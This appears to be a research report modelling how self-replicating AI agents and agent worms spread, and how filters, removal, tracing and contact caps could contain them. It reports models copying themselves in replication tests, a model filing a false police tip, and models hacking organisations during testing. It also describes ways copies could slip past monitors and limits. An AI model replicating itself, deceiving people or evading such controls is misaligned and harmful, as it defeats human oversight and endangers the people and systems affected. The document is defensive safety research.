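Cunningham and colleagues tested on 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work played no part in training, which is better than testing on the training examples. A stricter test would leave a whole class of attacks out of training and measure recall on that class. Even that test would cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

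### Measured recall against required recall

The next table shows what m would be if each measured figure were the recall on every handover and each miss were independent.

| Filter and test | Share caught | m at R = 5 | m at R = 20 | m at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on unfamiliar agent actions (Yang) | 47.1% | 2.6 | 10.6 | 53 |
| Self-assessment, all conversations flagged by a stronger classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | 78% | 1.1 | 4.4 | 22 |
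| One AI judge on agent actions (Yang) | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Self-assessment, high-priority conversations (Zhang and colleagues) | 94% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Classifier that reads internal activity, weapons questions (Cunningham and colleagues) | about 98.6% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| New Fable 5 classifier on one known technique (Anthropic) | over 99% | below 0.05 | below 0.2 | below 1 |
| Fixed rules and four AI judges on agent actions (Yang) | 99.6% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

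Most of these filters would be good enough at R = 5, but only the last three would be at R = 20. The result for weapons questions is fairly secure at R = 20, because the leak rate would reach 5% only if fewer than 28% of the attempts could have succeeded without a filter.

At R = 100, two filters still clear the threshold, but neither result is certain. The new Fable 5 classifier clears it for one technique, perhaps only just. Yang's combination missed two of 560 actions, so at 95% confidence its leak rate could be as high as 1.1%, which would give m = 1.1.

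None of these tests checked whether the filter would catch the successors of an item that got through. If it is more likely to miss those too, the values of m in the table are too low for the copies that matter most. Self-assessment also happens after the model answers, so its figures apply only if an operator can still stop the answer from being passed on. A low m is not reassuring for weapons instructions, which can cause a catastrophe without spreading.

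Anthropic has judged its filters inadequate for its next models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced further steps to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A developer can see failures that outsiders can't, and it loses revenue by waiting, so the pause is strong evidence that Anthropic considered the remaining risk too high. But the leak rate can't be inferred from the pause. The classifiers may miss too much, or they may reach the necessary recall only with more false alarms than users would accept.

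Amodei's wording also implies that a filter needs higher recall as models become more capable. In Air and colleagues' replication tests, Claude Opus 4 left a working copy in two of 36 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36, not counting refusals. If the success rate at every handover rose by the same factor and nothing else changed, R would be 14.5 times as high. An operator whose filter has 99% recall would then need about 99.93% recall to keep m unchanged.

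## Finding and removing copies that have already escaped

After a copy gets past the filter, an operator can still limit how long it runs. A copy that runs for half as long makes about half as many others, so an operator with a mediocre filter may contain the spread if it finds and removes escaped copies quickly.

### Removal against copying

Suppose each copy makes new ones at a steady rate β, and operators or machine owners remove copies at a rate δ, so that a copy lasts 1/δ on average. Then

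m = β/δ

and the number of copies grows at the rate β − δ. If the number doubles every five days when nobody removes any, β is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.14 a day, and the spread dies out if copies last less than 7.2 days on average.

| Average time to removal | m | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.2 | doubles every 6.6 days |
| 10 days | 1.4 | doubles every 18 days |
| 7.2 days | 1 | stays level |
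| 5 days | 0.69 | halves every 11 days |
| 2 days | 0.28 | halves every 1.9 days |

Copies must last, on average, less than 1.44 times as long as the population would take to double without removal. Air and colleagues' ten-day median for detecting an intrusion would be too long in this example. But m depends on the mean, which is probably longer still because some intrusions go unnoticed for months.

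A filter on every handover reduces β to β(1 − r), so halving the time to removal lowers m as much as halving the leak rate. With 90% recall, copies in the example could last up to 72 days on average and still die out. Faster removal may therefore take less effort than improving the filter if the filter already produces many false alarms for each extra catch. It helps less if the operator searches for escaped copies using the same features as the filter, because the search will tend to miss the copies the filter missed.

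### Copying before discovery

If an operator shuts down each copy as soon as somebody discovers it, whether the copies keep spreading depends on how much of their copying happens before discovery. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied the same problem for diseases, where doctors can isolate patients once symptoms appear. They use θ for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or comes from people who never develop any. If isolation is immediate and complete, m = Rθ, so the outbreak ends when θ is below 1/R, meaning that carriers infect fewer than one other person each, on average, while they have no symptoms.

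If isolation works only in a share ε of cases, the formula becomes

m = R(1 − ε + εθ)

At R = 5, θ must be below 20% to keep m below 1 if removal always works, and below 11% if it works 90% of the time. If removal works only 75% of the time, m is at least 1.25 even when the operator discovers every copy before it has made another.

The next table uses the estimates that Fraser and colleagues drew from earlier studies. The last column shows what m would be with perfect isolation.

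| Disease | R | θ | Rθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS (Hong Kong) | 2–4 | below 11% | below 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | up to 20% | up to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | up to 10.5 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | above 80% | above 0.8, up to about 5 |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox by these estimates, but it is harder to contain by isolation because most transmission happens before anyone has symptoms.

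For an AI agent, a symptom is anything that a monitor can recognise. An agent that copies itself before it does anything suspicious has a θ close to one, so removing it afterwards limits the damage it does but hardly affects its spread. If the monitor never recognises 5% of agents with R = 20, m is at least one even if the operator removes every other agent immediately.

Delays also raise θ. Suppose an agent with R = 20 copies itself at a steady rate and would run for 30 days if nobody looked for it. It makes a new copy every 1.5 days, so defenders have to find each agent within 1.5 days on average to keep m from exceeding 1. Each further day of delay adds about 0.67 to m.

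Fraser and colleagues point out that investigators can estimate θ early in an outbreak by checking how many infections came from someone without symptoms. An operator could similarly count how many copies came from a parent that the monitor had not yet flagged. The operator would have to do this in a sealed test where flagged copies keep running, because if it removed copies as soon as they were flagged, all new copies would come from unflagged parents, whatever θ is.

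### Tracing one copy to the next

Contact tracing shortens the delay by using each known case to look for the people it infected. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, tested tracing in a branching process with very uneven spread (a dispersion parameter of 0.16, as for SARS). They ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario and counted an outbreak as controlled if infections had stopped after 12 weeks. The model assumed that isolation always worked, so failures came from missed contacts and delays.

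In most scenarios at R = 1.5, tracing less than 50% of contacts was enough to control most outbreaks. Controlling most outbreaks took tracing more than 70% of contacts at R = 2.5 and more than 90% at R = 3.5. A filter on every handover would only need recall above 33%, 60% and 71%, respectively, at these three values of R. Tracing has to reach a larger share because contacts may infect others before anyone isolates them.

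In the main scenario, which had an R of 2.5 and 20 initial cases, tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks. That fell to 31% when the average delay between symptoms and isolation rose from 3.8 to 9.1 days, or to 37% when 10% of cases never had symptoms. Outbreaks with more initial cases were harder to control. With five initial cases, more than 40% of outbreaks ended without any tracing, but with 40, tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks.

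The evidence from real outbreaks is weaker. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found 18 modelling studies that consistently showed prompt, thorough tracing could stop the disease, for example by reducing the reproduction number from 2.2 to 0.57. The 14 observational studies also linked tracing to better control, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. They conclude that health workers have two to three days after symptoms appear to isolate a case and quarantine at least 80% of its contacts.

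An operator can trace AI agents through records of the processes they started, the messages they sent and the accounts they used. Tracing can find copies that the filter cannot recognise, because it relies on where a copy came from rather than what it contains. It can also be faster than tracing people. Hellewell and colleagues assumed that traced contacts are not isolated until they have symptoms, whereas an operator can shut down a suspect agent at once and follow its records to the next one.

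Tracing takes more work as an outbreak grows. Hellewell and colleagues note that 100 cases in a week with 20 contacts each would mean tracing 2,000 people. If 100 agents each tried to reach 200 machines, someone would have to check up to 20,000 machines. Tracing also stops at the first machine whose records an agent has deleted or the operator cannot read.

### Computer worms that outran their defenders

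The Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put its doubling time at about 37 minutes. Slammer was released in January 2003, about six months after a patch became available. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

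By the 1.44 rule, defenders would have had to remove each copy of Code Red within 53 minutes on average and each copy of Slammer within 12 seconds. Most owners of machines infected by Code Red took 16 days to fix the weakness, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*.

A simulation of the Code Red worm tested how quickly an automatic defence would have to react. In the model, each infected machine tries ten random internet addresses a second, and 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses belong to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. Blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected kept infections below 1% only if the defence reacted within 20 minutes, before the average infected machine had found its first victim, which is again the condition Rθ < 1.

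The other defence blocks the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. It could take up to two hours to react, because discovering one copy protects every machine at once. This advantage disappears if the worm changes its code so often that each copy needs a separate rule. Faster worms also leave less time. If each infected machine tried 1,000 addresses a second, the defence would have to react within two minutes.

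A quick reaction isn't enough if some routes stay open. Moore and colleagues simulated a defence run by the 100 best-connected internet providers against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second. The worm could infect 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the providers reacted. The researchers attribute this to the paths left unblocked, which made up 0.3% of paths between networks and 1.1% of paths between vulnerable machines.

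Such a small gap can matter because of how long machines stay infected. At 100 attempts a second, a machine that stays infected for a day has an R of about 680, so blocking 98.9% of paths leaves m at about 7.5. At Code Red's speed, R is about 68, and the same coverage lowers m to 0.75. These estimates assume that the open paths are spread evenly.

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through the JavaScript repository npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm used their account to publish infected versions of their own packages. Security researchers reported the worm about a day after the first known infected upload. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages. It also blocked new uploads containing the known malicious code, the second kind of defence that Moore and colleagues studied.

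In November 2025, a modified version of the worm infected roughly 800 packages and exposed stolen data in more than 25,000 code repositories. Removing the first worm had stopped its spread, but the package repository was still vulnerable to the modified version. GitHub had announced stricter publishing rules after the first wave, but they were not yet fully in force.

### How long AI misbehaviour has gone unnoticed

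On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found that it was marked as spam in their website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

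The model made no copies in this incident, but a similar delay could give an agent that did time to spread. Some of the 81 days may have passed after Anthropic found the tip, so the estimate below uses about two months for detection and reporting. It also uses an assumed doubling time of five days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation of doubling within days. If nobody removed any copies, 60 days would allow 12 doublings, or about 4,000 copies per seed. The full 81 days would allow about 75,000.

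Other incidents took longer to find. Anthropic first searched for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in July 2026, and the earliest cases it found dated to April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That search missed a fourth break-in, from January, and Anthropic identified the relevant transcripts only in August. These models were running in tests without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on released models, so it may detect break-ins by released models sooner.

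Companies can often contain a problem much faster than they can detect it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors using Anthropic's models without permission through an access path that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Earlier detection could have shortened the episode by weeks, far more than faster containment could have.

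The table shows how slowly a self-copying agent would have to spread for removal after each of these delays to contain it. The doubling times are for spread without removal, and each delay stands for the average life of a copy.

| Incident | Delay | Doubling time must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package on PyPI, until removal | about 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| Contractors' access path, until discovery | several weeks (taken as 21 days) | 15 days |
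| False police tip, until the police knew | 81 days | 56 days |
| Break-in of January 2026, until discovery | at least 6 months | about 4 months |

Only the first delay would be short enough for an agent that doubled every five days.

A monitor has more chances to notice a growing population of copies than a single false tip. Suppose each copy goes unnoticed for 81 days on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. If the copies double every five days, there is an even chance that somebody finds at least one within about 16 days, when there are about nine copies. If that discovery leads to all the others, through tracing or a rule that recognises them, the spread ends. If the operator has to discover each copy separately, m is about 11 and the population keeps growing.

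Anthropic has since added a faster check on its tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

The monitor's effect on spread would depend on what happens to the attempts it misses. If a similar monitor stopped 90% of copies immediately and the rest ran for 81 days, copies would last 8.1 days on average. With a five-day doubling time, m would be 1.12 and the spread would continue, even if the successors of a missed copy were as easy to catch as any others. Finding the missed copies after 60 days instead of 81 would lower m to 0.83 with the same recall.

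## When a rate limit does more than better detection

A rate limit caps how many machines, agents or people a copy can contact, regardless of what it sends. It therefore slows copies that no filter or monitor recognises, but it also slows legitimate users who make many contacts.

If a copy makes k contacts an hour, runs for L hours, and would succeed in a share p of its contacts without a filter, then

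m = k × L × p × (1 − r)

R is the product of the first three factors. If an agent contacts 30 others an hour, runs for 50 hours and would convert one contact in ten, R is 150, and a filter with 98% recall leaves m = 3. Halving the contacts per hour lowers m to 1.5. So does halving the running time, or halving the leak rate by raising recall from 98% to 99%.

These changes don't all gain the same amount of time. The table assumes that copies make contacts at a steady rate and that a running copy is equally likely to be found and removed in any hour.

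| Change | m | Number of running copies | Average number after a week, per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | doubles every 17 hours | 830 |
| Half the contacts | 1.5 | doubles every 69 hours | 5 |
| 99% recall instead of 98% | 1.5 | doubles every 69 hours | 5 |
| Half the running time | 1.5 | doubles every 35 hours | 29 |
| Half the contacts and half the running time | 0.75 | halves every 69 hours | 0.2 |

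Halving the running time delays the spread less than either of the other two single changes, because each copy still makes new ones just as fast while it runs. The table also shows that a limit can be worthwhile even when it leaves m above one, since five copies after a week are much easier to trace than 830.

### What each halving costs

A contact limit and a better filter have the same effect on copies that the filter can recognise, so an operator can choose whichever has the smaller drawbacks. In the bell-curve example, halving a 1% leak rate more than doubled the number of false alarms. A contact limit raises no such false alarms, but it delays or blocks legitimate users who exceed it.

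How much a limit disrupts legitimate users therefore depends on how differently they and the copies behave. If nearly all legitimate agents contact fewer than five others an hour, a cap of five lowers m from 3 to 0.5 and few users notice. If legitimate agents also make 30 contacts an hour, the same cap blocks five-sixths of their contacts, and a better filter is probably the better choice. Limits are well suited to networks with hubs. In the earlier hub example, a cap that affected only 1% of agents lowered m from 101 to 11.

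A rate limit also does more than better detection when misses are inherited, so that the filter never catches the copies of an output it missed. In this example, such copies have m = 150, and a cap of five contacts an hour lowers this to 25. To contain them without a filter, the operator would have to limit each copy to fewer than ten contacts in its lifetime.

### Hourly limits and total caps

An hourly limit caps k, the number of contacts a copy makes per hour, but not L, the number of hours it lasts. If nobody removes a copy, it can keep making contacts slowly for months, and m, the average number of new copies each copy produces, eventually exceeds one. A cap on each copy's total contacts limits k × L, so a copy can't exceed the cap by lasting longer.

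On a platform where agents start other agents, an operator can cap the number of attempts directly. If each agent may make at most three attempts in total, m cannot exceed 3(1 − r), so recall above 67% keeps m below 1 however long the agent runs. But agents that the filter cannot recognise could still triple each generation.

If an agent and all its descendants share an allowance of 50 new agents, a chain can't exceed 51 copies, whatever the filter misses. This works only if the operator has reliable records of which agent started which, and agents have no way to start others outside the platform. If a legitimate project needed 60 agents, someone would have to decide whether to grant an exception.

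### Contacts, cleaning and recall for an agent worm

The AgentWorm projection, which drew on infection trials with OpenClaw agents, allows a comparison of contact limits, removal and filtering. Zhang and colleagues did not include a filter, but it is easy to add one with recall r. In each cycle, an infected agent infects kp(1 − r) others, where k is now the number of contacts per cycle. Operators then clean a share γ of all infected agents, old and new. The number of infected agents therefore changes each cycle by the factor

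(1 + kp(1 − r))(1 − γ)

The infection dies out when this factor is below one, which is the same as

kp(1 − r) < γ/(1 − γ)

The success rate p was 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models tested, and 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, the least resistant. At p = 40%, with five contacts and 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the filter needs 97.4% recall. Reducing contacts to one per cycle lowers the required recall to 87%. Keeping five contacts but cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle lowers it to 50%.

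These figures assume that operators can clean a new infection before it spreads. If every infected agent makes its contacts for at least one cycle before anyone can clean it, the condition becomes kp(1 − r) < γ. The lower end of each range in the table assumes early cleaning, and the upper end assumes late cleaning.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Recall needed at 40% success | Recall needed at 84% success |
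|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 97.4–97.5% | 98.7–98.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 87–87.5% | about 94% |
| 5 | 50% | 50–75% | 76–88% |
| 1 | 50% | none | 0–40% |

Reducing contacts from five to one multiplies the tolerable leak rate by five. Cleaning half of the infected agents instead of 5% multiplies it by 10 to 19, but this is harder because operators have to find half of them in every cycle, while a contact limit works without finding any.

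Whether an infection persists can depend on when agents are cleaned. Zhang and colleagues projected that the infection would die out even without a filter at the average success rate of 63%, with one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned. With late cleaning under the same conditions, m would be 1.26 and the infection would persist.

Operators can also limit repeated attempts on the same target. In the trials, an infected agent could try up to three times, and the average success rate across the five models rose from 46% after the first attempt to 63% after the third. Allowing only one attempt per contact would therefore lower m by about a quarter, as much as raising recall from 98% to 98.5%. The extra attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5.

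### Throttles and scan caps for computer worms

Security researchers worked on limiting contact between machines after the fast worms of the early 2000s. An infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as possible, while an ordinary one mostly returns to those it has contacted recently. So Williamson proposed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) to limit only connections to machines that the sender had not contacted recently.

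*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a rate limit on connections to new machines. Each computer could connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently, and to one new machine per second. Further attempts waited in a queue. If the queue reached 100, the program blocked all new connections. Because the throttle queues most excess connections instead of refusing them, a false alarm usually delays a user by about a second.

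The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A test worm that tried 20 addresses a second made five connections in the 5.4 seconds before the throttle stopped it. The times differ because the queue grows each second by the number of attempts minus one. A worm that tries two addresses a second would need about 100 seconds to fill the queue, and one that tries a single address a second would never fill it.

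Such a slow worm can still spread. About one internet address in 11,930 belonged to a machine that Code Red could infect. An infected machine that tried one address a second would find a victim every 3.3 hours on average. The number of infected machines would double every 2.3 hours at first, compared with 37 minutes for the real Code Red. Defenders would have more time, but to stop the spread they would still have to remove each copy within 3.3 hours on average.

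Sellke and colleagues closed this gap by capping the total number of different addresses a machine may contact in a long period, such as a month. For a worm that tries random addresses, p is the share that belong to vulnerable machines. If M is the cap, each infected machine infects Mp others on average, so the worm is certain to die out if and only if

M ≤ 1/p

That gives a cap of about 11,930 addresses for Code Red and 35,791 for Slammer, which has a higher cap because fewer machines were vulnerable to it. A lower cap keeps the outbreak smaller. If Code Red started from ten machines, a cap of 10,000 would give a 95% chance of no more than 150 infections in total, and a cap of 5,000 would give the same chance of no more than 27.

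The researchers compared these caps with a month of normal traffic from 1,645 machines at a research laboratory. About 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the most active one contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would have stopped Code Red without affecting any of these machines. In this case, a limit that ignores content separates harmful from harmless machines better than most filters could.

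The cap still depends on some detection. Each machine gets a new allowance every month, so Sellke and colleagues require a thorough check of every machine before each reset. The check can still miss many infected machines. With a cap of 5,000, an infected machine infects 0.42 others per month on average. If each monthly check finds a share q of the infected machines, an infection lasts 1/q months on average, so m is 0.42/q and stays below one as long as q is above 42%. But if the checks always miss the same worm, it will eventually spread.

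### Why an AI worm would need a tighter cap

An AI worm that adapts its attacks can infect a larger share of machines than Code Red could, so containing it requires a lower cap. In the earlier example, each new copy takes about 130 attempts, so a cap of 5,000 addresses would leave m at 39.

A cap of 100 would lower m to 0.78, but up to 3% of the laboratory's machines, or about 50, would have exceeded it in a month. The operator could instead set the cap at 1,000, which only six machines exceeded, and add a filter that stops 90% of the break-in attempts. This combination also gives m = 0.78. Neither measure would contain the worm alone, because m would be 7.8 with only the cap and have no fixed upper limit with only the filter.

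A worm that chooses its targets is even harder to contain with a cap on contacts. Sellke and colleagues assumed that a worm picks addresses at random and left more selective worms for later work. If an agent finds a list of vulnerable machines and succeeds against 39% of them, three contacts are enough for m to exceed one. No useful machine could work under a cap that low, so the defence would have to rely on filtering, removal or repairs to the listed machines.

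### How many machines need the limit

A throttle stops the worm from leaving a machine but not from infecting it. If a fraction a of machines have a throttle that stops the worm from leaving at all, m falls from R to R(1 − a), and the early spread takes 1/(1 − a) times as long. That is twice as long with 50% of machines covered, four times with 75% and ten times with 90%.

Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm in a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on 75%, the worm infected about half of the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. It did not spread when every machine had a throttle. Jamil and Chen found a similarly steep relationship in a model, where the slowdown grew exponentially with the share of protected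 machines (*Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*).

A throttle mainly protects other people's machines, so owners have little reason to install one, and the first to do so hardly slow the worm. A limit on a shared connection avoids this problem because it covers every machine whose traffic passes through. A limit on the internet's backbone can slow a worm about as much as separate limits on all the machines behind it. The equivalent for AI agents would be a limit on the platform that carries their messages, instead of a setting that each agent's owner has to switch on.

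### Limits on forwarding

Messaging services have applied similar limits to people. WhatsApp used to let users forward a message to 20 chats at once, but reduced the limit to five after false rumours spread through the service. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) simulated this change on networks of real public groups, most of them about politics, in Brazil, India and Indonesia.

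In a comparison of limits of five, 20 and 256 groups, lower limits slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more but did not stop messages that many readers wanted to pass on. Even with a limit of five, such a message could reach the whole network.

The size of the groups explains much of this. A WhatsApp group could have 256 members at the time, so five groups could contain up to 1,275 other people. If one reader in 100 forwards the message to five full groups of new readers, R is almost 13. A limit of one group would still leave R at about 2.6. If people forwarded the message only to individuals, the same limit of five would give R = 0.05. Capping the number of readers would therefore reduce R much more than capping the number of chats.

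The simulation may also make the limit look stronger than it is. In the model, a user can send a message to at most five groups in total, but the real limit applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again. The study simulates only public groups and does not compare actual forwarding before and after WhatsApp changed the limit.

Delay can be enough when interest in a message fades quickly. De Freitas Melo and colleagues found that 80% of the images in their data circulated for no more than two days. If the limit makes people forward an image half as often during those two days, m is halved. For a message that stays interesting for months, the same limit mostly postpones the spread. The researchers tested this by simulating messages with fixed lifetimes. With a forwarding limit of five, messages that lasted 100 simulation steps reached more than half of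 the users, and those that lasted 150 steps reached nearly everyone.

One suggestion is to use the delay from a rate limit to find a harmful message and switch off forwarding for it. The time available varies widely. In a version of the model based on observed times between posts, a message reached 60% of users in India within 200 minutes, partly because automated accounts posted quickly there. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

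### Several weak measures together

Because the factors of m multiply, several modest measures can do as much as one strong one. Three measures that each lower a different factor by 30% together reduce m by 66%, about as much as raising recall from 97% to 99%.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) studied such combinations in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* by applying a model to 10.5 million tweets. They found that common measures often achieve little alone, mainly because each works well only at a strength that platforms are unlikely to reach. For example, removing false posts is very effective, but a platform can seldom remove more than a small fraction of them.

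A modest combination of measures slows 5% of content by a tenth after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. A prompt to users reduces the sharing of misinformation by another tenth, and large accounts lose access after three violations. In the model, combining these measures substantially reduced the spread of misinformation.

The branching formula suggests why such small changes can matter. Together, the prompt and the slowdown reduce sharing by only about 10% on average, because the slowdown covers so little content. If m is 0.9, that reduction lowers m to about 0.81 and shortens the average chain from ten copies to about five. If m is 2, it falls only to about 1.8, and wide spread remains likely. Combining modest measures therefore helps most when m is already close to one.

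### Automatic halts in a simulated market

Limits can also help when agents affect one another without passing anything on. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which AI trading agents react to news and to a shared price. Their simulation directly compares a detection measure with limits that ignore content, although it has no m because it is not a branching process.

In an initial test, three language models read an unsourced headline about an investigation into a company. Two of them sold in every case and the third in 77% of cases, and they nearly always sold the whole holding. Hundreds of simulated agents with these habits then traded one stock for an hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A crash meant that the price fell at least 5% below the stock's true value.

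When the agents ran on DeepSeek, the headline crashed the market in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The market could absorb sales from about 100 agents in one four-minute cycle, but not from 200.

A source check that stops agents from acting on unconfirmed headlines prevents the crash if it never fails. When it missed a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80–100% of runs, because 200 agents acted on the headline. To leave only 100, the check would need to stop 87.5% of 800 agents or 99% of 10,000, if the market stayed the same size.

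With both limits in place, no run crashed, even when the source check's recall was only 50%. One limit was an automatic freeze, which blocked new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% and capped its holding at 300 shares. The freeze had the larger effect. With 400 agents and no source check, it reduced the average fall in price from about 9.6% to 1.1%, while the loss limit alone reduced it to 3.6%.

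The limits also helped when there was no false headline to detect. A large sale by an outside trader lowered the price by 9.2% without any AI agents in the market, and by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents reacted to the fall. A source check made no difference, but either limit brought the fall back to 9.2%. The fall was also smaller when the agents made decisions less often. It was 17.3% when they decided every four minutes and 35.9% when they decided every minute.

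### False halts and badly designed limits

The freeze sometimes halted trading even when there was no shock. It halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour, for a total of about six minutes. It halted agents based on Google's Gemini model 2.4 times an hour, for about 24 minutes, because their own trades moved the price more. A less sensitive trigger reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 halts an hour and still prevented most of the damage. An operator has to balance false halts against protection, as with a filter's threshold.

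A limit with the wrong trigger can fail completely. US exchanges pause trading in large stocks when the price stays at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. This pause never started in 300 simulated runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

A limit that triggers the wrong response can be worse than no limit. When the researchers replaced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares instead of halting the agent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale lowered the price and pushed other agents past their own limits, triggering more sales. A limit on self-copying agents could fail in a similar way if an agent that reached its cap automatically handed its unfinished work to a new agent with a fresh allowance.

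The numbers depend on the simulated market, which resembled one for a thinly traded stock, and on the agents sharing the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. Partial source checks are therefore less certain to fail with real agents than with the simulated ones, but they can still fail if there are enough agents.

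### Ways around a limit

A cap per account does little if one user can open many accounts. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, a user capped at ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting a dangerous answer, but ten accounts raise this to 63%. The cap should therefore apply to something a user can't easily get more of, such as a verified identity or a payment method.

If one dangerous answer can do all the harm, limits on copying come too late, and only the filter and the cap on attempts can help.

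Copies may also spread through a channel that the limit doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues tested a control in OpenClaw that restricts which commands an agent may run. It blocked every harmful command in their trials, but infected agents could still spread the instruction through messages and files. They passed it on in 70% of cases, compared with 76% without the control. An operator who counted only harmful commands would have wrongly concluded that the infection had stopped.

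Limits that interrupt legitimate work may not last. Zhang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then chose a weaker setting. Of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files they could analyse in April 2026, only three placed any restrictions on commands.

Published trading agents also lack basic limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 research designs, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Conventional trading programs already face stricter rules. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

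### Choosing between the measures

The table lists the measure to consider first in each situation. An operator will often need a second one as well.

| Situation | First measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies make far more contacts than legitimate users | Total cap on contacts | A cap of 5,000 addresses a month would have contained Code Red without affecting any of 1,645 normal machines |
| Legitimate users make as many contacts as copies | Better detection | A cap would block useful and harmful contacts equally |
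| Copies inherit a feature that the filter misses | Shared allowance for each agent and its descendants | It limits the chain without recognising any copy |
| Copies run for a long time before anyone finds them | Faster removal | Cleaning 50% instead of 5% of infected agents per cycle lets a filter miss 10–19 times as much |
| Spread is faster than people can respond | Automatic halt | A freeze reduced the simulated fall in price from 9.6% to 1.1% |
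| One message reaches a large group | Cap on readers, or a check before delivery | Forwarding to five full groups can reach 1,275 people |
| m is only slightly above or below one | Several modest measures | Lowering m from 0.9 to 0.81 nearly halves the average chain |
| Only some owners would install a limit | Limit on the shared platform or connection | Throttles on half of the machines hardly slowed Nimda |
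| Copies spread outside the operator's systems | Higher recall before release | The operator's later limits and filters do not reach them |
| A single copy can cause the whole harm | Higher recall before release, with a cap on attempts per person | Limits on copying come too late |
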